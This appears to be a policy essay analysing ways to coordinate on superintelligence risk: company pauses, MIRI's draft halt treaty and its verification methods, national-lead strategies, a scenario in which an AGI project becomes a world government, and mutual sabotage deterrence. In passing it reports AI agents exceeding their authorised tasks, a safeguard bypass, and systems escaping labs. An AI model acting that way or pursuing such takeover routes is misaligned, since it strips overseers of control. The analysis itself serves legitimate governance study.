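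His plan has three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it was following its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

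The plan fits the race model because it starts among American companies, whose leaders have some reason to trust each other, and tries to preserve a lead over the more hostile competitor. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. This would give the democracies more room for caution, but it would also give China a reason to see the whole proposal as an attempt to hold it back. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, did see it that way. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

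Teams in those models choose their safety levels without seeing what the others have chosen. The evaluators could change this by confirming that a rival was taking precautions, which would let a company be careful on condition that the rival was too. The effect would depend on what they disclosed, since proof that a rival is careful may ease the pressure to race, but news that it has nearly caught up may add to it.

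Elon Musk endorsed the idea but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about a system that escaped from the laboratory during training.

### The company pauses of August and September 2026

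OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, this time until it was confident in additional safeguards. The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond their authorised tasks.

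The companies' voluntary pause, despite a fierce race, is consistent with the model if their lead was large or enmity was low. The model doesn't predict that everyone goes as fast as possible, because a leader can take precautions up to *d*/*e*. Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up, and that China is even further behind. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could both give up a few weeks of their lead without losing the race.

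A large lead over everyone else doesn't explain why the two companies would risk falling behind each other. Part of the reason may be that the first pauses came close together. If one company is eight weeks ahead and both stop for two weeks, it is still eight weeks ahead. Their enmity may also be fairly low, since the head of each company might much prefer the other's safe success to a catastrophe. Altman's public support for Amodei is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because supportive statements are easy to make.

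The companies may also have paused out of self-interest, because a firm whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. Stafford and colleagues extend their model to risks that fall mainly on whoever deploys the technology. Competition can still push states into taking such risks, but each state also has a selfish reason for caution. The incidents of 2026 were small enough for the companies to survive and learn from them. States in the original model get no such warnings, because the only possible accident ends the game.

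Stronger evidence against the model would be a company giving up its lead to a hostile rival that was close behind and still racing. Amodei comes close to claiming this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out by doing so, but says that at other times it doesn't. He adds that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race too.

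The pauses therefore neither refute nor confirm the model. Anyone can explain a pause afterwards by saying the lead must have been large or the enmity low. To test the model, researchers would have to estimate both beforehand and then see whether companies drop precautions as their rivals get closer.

Applying the results to governments also requires care. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same courts and could be bound by the same law, so either could slow down in the hope that regulators would soon make the other do so. The United States and China have no common authority above them. If either slowed down, it would have to rely on its lead, the other's restraint or a treaty it could verify.

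## A draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence

Rivals in an AI race could both gain from binding rules, provided each could check that the other obeyed. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI proposed such rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. The treaty would put into effect the long halt that two of the four, Barnett and Scher, had already proposed.

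They argue that a halt has to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing to stop others, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are for catching up to the 2025 frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

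### What the treaty would ban

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. Proving intent was the difficulty with nuclear plants in 1946. But a company that broke the limit with a harmless translation system would fall under the same presumption as a secret military project.

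The limits apply to compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, often measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other runs above 10^22 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector both have to approve |
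| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |

The upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using these models, but training a new one on that scale would need an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, and they chose low ones because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system.

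A halt also has to cover research, because better methods let developers get more from the same compute. Article VIII would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on faster AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish such work, though research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think it is unavoidable here. Their closest precedent is the American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. A case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have decided the matter, but the government dropped it in 1979.

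### Finding and following the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The draft treaty measures them in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above this size. Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models.

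The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so cheating with a cluster too small to require registration would be slow. However, small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

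New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. Taiwan could hardly sign as a state without China's agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

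### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body beneath it would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. The council could act only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could propose amendments, but the council could ignore their proposals and adopt its own amendments without their consent.

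The draft's place on the range from information sharing to world government therefore depends on the country. It is a verified treaty for the United States and China, because neither has to accept a new rule that it opposes, but a supranational authority for every other country that joins. If France joined, for example, a French laboratory could not begin a medium-sized training run until an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing. Much of the case against a world government would not apply to this authority, because it would have only one task.

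A country could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked on superintelligence, the remaining parties could still use force against it. On paper, these terms would also apply to the United States and China, though it is hard to see who would enforce them against either.

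Countries that never joined would face the same threat. Parties would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, as MIRI's *Summary* explains, but they would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts by others. Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing AI facilities. A party should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. If it had credible evidence, it could then act without the council's permission, and the council would review the action afterwards. The draft forbids using these actions to take territory or replace a government.

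Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That is a bold reading, since Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a treaty does not normally bind states that haven't accepted it. For states outside the treaty, the arrangement would be less like shared law than like an alliance of strong states giving orders to weaker ones.

Scher and colleagues answer the fear of authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. But this argument assumes that somebody could control it, which they think unlikely. It should therefore persuade people who are optimistic about control more than people who share their doubts. The halt could also outlast the danger, since either member of the council could refuse to lift it.

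### Which checks exist and which need development

Verification has been part of arms control for decades, but AI needs some new methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of development. They add that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras don't need chips that report their own location. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 further measures for checking limits on research, only some of which are ready.

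| Method | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Confirm that declared chips stay where they are | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Reveal secret projects | Ready |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevent large training runs | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Chips that report their location | Reveal smuggling without a visit | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
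| A secure processor attached to each AI chip | Check what the chip is doing | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Catch false reports about how chips were used | Needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets |
| AI that reviews code | Detect banned research in declared laboratories | Similar tools look for bugs, but cheats might fool them |

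Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips and only slow links between groups. Each group could then run an existing model, which requires little data exchange with the outside, but the groups could not efficiently train a new one together, because training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Better methods of training across distant sites would undermine this restriction, which is one reason the draft bans research on them.

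Limits on research are harder to check because research leaves few physical traces, so inspectors could begin by monitoring researchers. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview such researchers, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. Whistleblowers could receive asylum and might also receive money, as they do from the American financial regulator, which has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010.

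Scher thinks secret data centres are the most difficult problem. He cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The draft leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored, so someone could do a good deal of banned research on chips that are legal to own. Using the results would be harder, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A cheat would want to test them on a large cluster, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code.

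The draft is weakest when one of the two leading powers is the suspect. A surprise inspection of an undeclared site needs the consent of the whole council, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, gives the suspected state no right to refuse, although no member has ever requested such an inspection. Bernard Baruch rejected such a veto in 1946. The draft tries to compensate for the veto by giving both powers all the technical body's information and leaving each free to spy on the other.

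Automated AI research could make the best verification methods less useful. Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project might then need chips but hardly any people, leaving few staff to interview and few potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would also have to monitor the use of existing models, not just the training of new ones. Monitoring all use of AI would be far more invasive, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason to halt before such systems exist.

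### How long a fixed limit lasts

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 5.3 for the yearly factor. If that factor is *g*, a training run at the limit after *t* years can match one that used *g*^*t* times as much compute when the limit was set.

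| Yearly gain | Value of a run at the limit after three years | Time until a run of 10^22 FLOP matches one of 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 6 times as much | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 2.6 years |

A sixfold annual gain is slightly outside the interval, but AI systems that do research could make progress faster than it has been. Progress also comes in jumps, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own. But Scher notes that some of the most important advances have different effects in small and large runs, so an average for the whole field may not apply to a small secret project.

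Every run above 10^22 FLOP would have to use techniques from an approved list, so developers could not freely use new methods in runs that inspectors monitored. The danger comes from runs that nobody inspects. Sixteen H100s would need two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP today. If new methods made training three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could match that run's result in about 27 days. With sixfold yearly gains, they would need three to four days.

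One answer is to lower the limits. The head of the technical body could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The United States and China would therefore have to agree to any lasting reduction. To keep up with threefold gains each year for three years, the largest cluster allowed without registration would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

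Their main answer is to ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% the limit would take thirty years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in three. That could be long enough for the halt MIRI wants. But a tenth of the effort might produce more than a tenth of the progress, because researchers would pursue the easiest or most promising ideas first, and AI could replace some of the missing researchers. How long the treaty lasts therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

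### States that refuse to stop

Even perfect verification would only reveal a violation, not stop it. Critics object that a treaty can't stop a determined state without a world government to enforce it. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and with superintelligence one such failure could cause human extinction. Some readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, find its call for a treaty absurdly mild given that it predicts extinction.

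Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that no leader who understood the threat would want to build superintelligence, because it would kill the leader too. North Korea has nuclear weapons but hasn't used them, since its rulers know they would not survive doing so. If a leader did misjudge the danger, an alliance of major powers could warn that it would treat the project as a threat to its members' lives and use military force if necessary.

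This reply depends on what leaders believe. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a state might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but a leader might believe them.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a leader values successfully building superintelligence at 1, extinction at 0, and being caught and stopped by force at 0.2. Obeying the treaty is worth 0.9 to a leader comfortable with the present world and 0.3 to one who expects to lose power. If the leader puts the risk of extinction at *p* and the chance of being stopped in time at *q*, the expected value of cheating is (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + 0.2*q*. The table gives the lowest *q* at which cheating is no better than obeying.

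| Leader's estimate of extinction risk | Comfortable leader | Desperate leader |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 87% |
| 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% |

The payoffs are invented, but they show where each side has a point. At a risk of 95%, neither leader wants to cheat, so the treaty needs no enforcement. At 5%, a small chance of being stopped deters a comfortable leader, but a desperate one cheats unless that chance is very high. Secret data centres matter most in that last case, because the other parties have to find a data centre before they can stop it.

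In a May 2026 post about calls for a treaty, MIRI (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was far lower, at 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% should be enough to persuade governments to act. It is enough reason to want a treaty, but a leader who believed the risk was 10% might want everyone else to stop and still be tempted to continue in secret. The treaty would be self-enforcing only if leaders accepted an estimate much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

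The example of North Korea also supports the critics more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. Its rulers have avoided using their nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty was supposed to stop them from building any. A bomb can sit unused for decades, but a superintelligent system might escape as soon as it existed, so an AI treaty has to prevent anyone from building one, which the nuclear treaty failed to do with weapons in North Korea.

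Force has a mixed record as a substitute for agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. An alliance that included the United States and China could probably intimidate most other countries, but attacking either of them for breaking the treaty could start a nuclear war. A world government would not avoid this difficulty, because creating one would require persuading or defeating the same nuclear powers.

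A less violent option is to build enforcement into the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's declared clusters. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either measure would reduce the benefit of withdrawing from the treaty, but neither would affect chips that inspectors had never found. The draft includes neither measure because it is meant to require as little as possible.

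Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign their treaty soon. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and the version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published in conference proceedings in July repeats this. They therefore outline a gradual route that would begin with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. The two countries would then tell each other about large training runs, test verification methods and only later accept binding limits.

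Arms control has often developed in this way, but here delay makes the limits less effective, because the draft based them on the methods of mid-2025. If efficiency has kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the limit in October 2026 was already equivalent to one using more than three times as much compute when the limit was chosen, and governments had not yet completed the first stage.

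## Two national alternatives, keeping a lead and deterring rivals

Governments that refuse a treaty like MIRI's can still try to protect themselves. A country that leads in AI can try to keep its lead, and a country that is behind can threaten to sabotage the leader's projects. Neither approach requires a government to obey anyone else. If either is stable, premise 3 of the One World claim is false, because something other than binding coordination would work.

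### The case for a national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for an American lead in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, after which progress could become very fast and very dangerous. As in the original race model, a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. He thought it would need a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two. He therefore thought people who cared about safety should want the United States to be well ahead.

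Without such a lead, the United States would have to trust its rivals to slow down too, and supporters of a lead have historical reasons for distrust. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, sees the same danger of cheating in AI agreements as in the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control. Germany secretly developed forbidden weapons in the 1920s. The Soviet Union built a large radar that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989. The institute adds that China trails in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. These are good reasons to insist on verification, but weaker reasons to reject an agreement that includes it. If both countries stopped, the United States would stay ahead, and China would gain only if it cheated undetected.

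National control also leaves decisions with people whom voters can remove. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted governments "accountable to the people they serve" to shape those decisions, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He concluded that this would require international cooperation, but a nationalist can accept the need for accountability and reject that conclusion. American voters can replace a president who handles AI badly, but they would have little influence over an international council.

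The political philosopher Yoram Hazony defends independent states more generally in *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018). He argues that people make sacrifices for a nation they feel loyal to, that nobody knows enough to govern all of humanity well, and that independent nations can try different ways of living and copy what works. This last argument, like Hanson's and Lerner's arguments for variety, fails for superintelligence if one country's mistake can kill everyone. The argument from accountability has a similar limit, since Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and everyone else would share the risk without a vote.

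It is also hard to cite Hazony in support of a decisive American lead, because he opposes empires and any attempt to impose one political order on the world, including an American one. A lead that let the United States make every other country obey would destroy the independence he values.

To use a lead for safety, a country has to know how far ahead it is. Suppose the United States believes it is twelve months ahead and sets aside six months for safety work. If its rival is actually three months behind, the rival catches up halfway through. The leader also has to be willing to give up some of its lead, and in 2026 the American government has shown little sign that it is.

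### American policy in 2026

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He claimed to be ahead of China "by a lot" and promised to stay ahead. His administration had already published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 measures in July 2025, and that November it compared a national programme of AI for science to the Manhattan Project in an executive order. These dates come from *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams.

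Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" in AI, though he also said the Department of Justice would watch it closely. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse. The decision whether to give up some of the lead for safety has therefore mostly fallen to the companies. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council on 23 September that they would slow down if necessary. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models since first calling for a slower pace.

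On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor may well catch careless practices, but a company that found the precautions too burdensome could abandon them without breaking the law, so the accord does little to change the incentives in a race.

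The government can be much more forceful. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was concerned about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

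Supporters of national control can point out that one government acted within weeks, without having to persuade any other. But the order restricted who could use the models, which does nothing about a system that escapes from its developer. It also interrupted service for Americans, who were not its target. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without consulting their governments, which gives those governments a reason to want AI of their own.

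### Where a decisive lead ends

A small lead leaves little time for safety work, while a very large one may leave no other country independent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having set one up. It could happen in four steps:

1. The project makes an AI that does what it is told, so somebody has to decide whose orders it follows. The obvious choice is the project's own board.
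2. The AI improves itself so quickly that it soon becomes superintelligent. Forethought calls this an intelligence explosion.
3. Before anyone can catch up, the project uses its AI to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries. It also stops everyone else from building superintelligence.
4. The project then decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, but nobody could make it do so.

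Forethought considers this plausible but not certain. If progress is slow, or depends on suppliers outside the project, competitors may keep up. A private company is the least likely to rule the world, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. Other countries could restrain a national project until it shared its AI, either by threatening war or by withholding parts that chip factories need.

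The note then suggests how to organise such a project in case it does become a government:

| Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|
| A government leads the project | A company's AI might obey its chief executive or its largest shareholders |
| Several governments share control | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it |
| The members are democracies | The United States would probably refuse to share power with every country |
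| The arrangement expires after some years | People will be better at designing a permanent one later, with AI to help them |
| Countries have fixed votes, weighted so that small states do not dominate | If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens |
| Outsiders receive large benefits and believable promises of independence | They would have less reason to steal the AI, neglect safety or attack |

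Forethought holds these views weakly, and claims only that the possibility of a world government makes each feature more desirable. The restriction to democracies is the most contentious feature. According to the note, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is a gain of only one. This compares ratios, but counted in people, extending representation from 800 million to eight billion would add 7.2 billion, 72 times as many as the first step. Using ratios makes sense if the aim is to include a variety of moral views, since a hundred million people probably hold most of them already, but it makes less sense if each person has a right to a say in who governs them.

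Forethought also worries that a global electorate would be less democratic. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% did, which is much lower but still worrying for a world government.

The promise to outsiders is the hardest part to carry out. Outsiders would have to believe it before the project succeeded, and nobody could enforce it afterwards. A country that doesn't believe it has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney mentions a partial remedy, which is to build the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule. He thinks the United States may be unwilling to limit itself this much.

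### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on this reason in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance over it or losing control of a system that could kill everyone, and that a national project to monopolise superintelligence would therefore provoke attacks instead of bringing security. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

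Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. A state could begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. If the threat works, nobody starts such a project, because everyone expects it to fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage looks feasible because frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best hardware for months or years, and most laboratories have poor security. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is finished. The saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, as long as the developer expects somebody to interfere.

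Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would drift into this situation anyway, and suggest ways to make it less dangerous. States would tell each other which actions would provoke which responses. They would prepare cyberattacks so that they would not have to start with missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They would also develop inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

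### When a state would strike

A simple condition shows how much depends on those inspections. Let *q* be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival is close to superintelligence, *L* the loss it would suffer if the rival succeeded, and *C* the cost of striking, including any retaliation. If the state waits, its expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it strikes, and the strike works, it loses *C* whether or not the rival was close. It therefore does better to strike when

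*q* × *L* > *C*

or, equivalently, when *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. With *L* = 100 and *C* = 20, the line is at *q* = 0.2. A state that puts the chance at 0.1 expects to lose 10 by waiting, so it waits. At 0.3 it expects to lose 30, so it strikes. Peace depends on whether its analysts can tell a chance of one in ten from a chance of three in ten, when the rival may be hiding the evidence.

One intelligence report could make that much difference. Suppose the state starts with an estimate of 0.1 that a rival is close. Its spies raise the alarm 80% of the time when a rival is close and 20% of the time when it isn't. In 100 cases, 10 rivals are close and 8 of them set off an alarm. The other 90 set off 18 false alarms. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is therefore 8/26, or about 31%. The state strikes, and about seven times in ten it hits a project that posed no imminent threat.

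False alarms also accumulate. If the same spies, with their 20% false alarm rate, assess a rival once a year and it never comes close, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If only 1% of harmless cases produced an alarm, that chance would fall to about 10%, and nine in ten alarms would be correct. Better inspection could prevent most mistaken attacks, but the rival would have to allow it.

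The line moves when the costs change. The figures in this table are invented, like those above:

| Situation | *L* | *C* | Strike when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting example | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| A cheap cyberattack that is hard to trace | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| A missile attack on a nuclear power | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| The rival's success would do less harm | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |

States would thus begin minor sabotage on slight suspicion but fire missiles only when fairly sure. Building data centres in remote places lowers *C*, because an attack would kill fewer people. This makes the threat more believable but also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

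Experts disagree about *L*. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect their controls from computer networks. If he is right, a country that loses the race keeps its ultimate protection against invasion. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that decisions depend on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent will use a high value of *L*.

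### Whether sabotage would be enough to deter

The condition above assumes that a strike succeeds. If a strike prevents the loss only with probability *r*, the state strikes when *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*. In the starting example, *r* = 0.5 raises the threshold for *q* from 0.2 to 0.4. If *r* is below 0.2, the state never strikes, even when it is certain that its rival is close.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to think *r* is low. A developer can restore a corrupted training run from a saved copy. The computer worm Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI admits that a few games are a limited sample.

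Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a related objection: a state threatened with sabotage may as well try, because it loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. For example, if success is worth 100 and sabotage has a 90% chance of working, an attempt is still worth 10 on average. The threat deters only if trying would also bring losses greater than 10, through wasted money or danger of war. A threat to bomb power stations or impose a blockade could raise those losses enough, but it would also make a wider war more likely.

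Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. It might also choose less risky methods if rivals threatened to attack only the riskiest ones. And if it kept fortifying its project and refusing to negotiate, everyone would know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but a weaker defence of MAIM as protection against extinction, since a delayed superintelligence can still escape.

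### Red lines and hidden progress

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the red line in the nuclear case is clear, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI, however, improves gradually, and MIRI warns that a state could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that waiting for this would leave almost no margin for error, and that the recursion might be over before a rival noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. But the approach to their line is also gradual. In his first September essay, Amodei already cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason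 to slow down. A rival would have to judge how much human help still counted as human research.

They add that threats can work without precise limits. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who don't know exactly when NATO would shoot them down but are more careful because it might. Ambiguity can deter attackers who know what they are doing, as in these examples, but an AI company might cross a line by accident because a new model's abilities are hard to predict.

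Distant rivals know even less. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, reveal only part of a country's progress. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less hardware than they expected. Rivals could also overestimate progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

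Spying can give a state a better idea of a rival's progress, but it can also make matters worse. An agent who copies files to measure that progress may be stealing the means to overtake the rival, and the rival can't easily tell the difference. The rival may also plant false evidence that it is behind. Barnett and Scher note the uncomfortable requirement that security be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let in a foreign government.

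MIRI also considers the plan circular, because states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but MIRI says this seems unprecedented and would probably meet resistance.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but reply that this would be true in any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack each other even without MAIM, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits first. This is a good answer to people who prefer an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that MAIM is better than a treaty, under which states would stop the race and look for hidden projects together.

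### How a threat could lead to war

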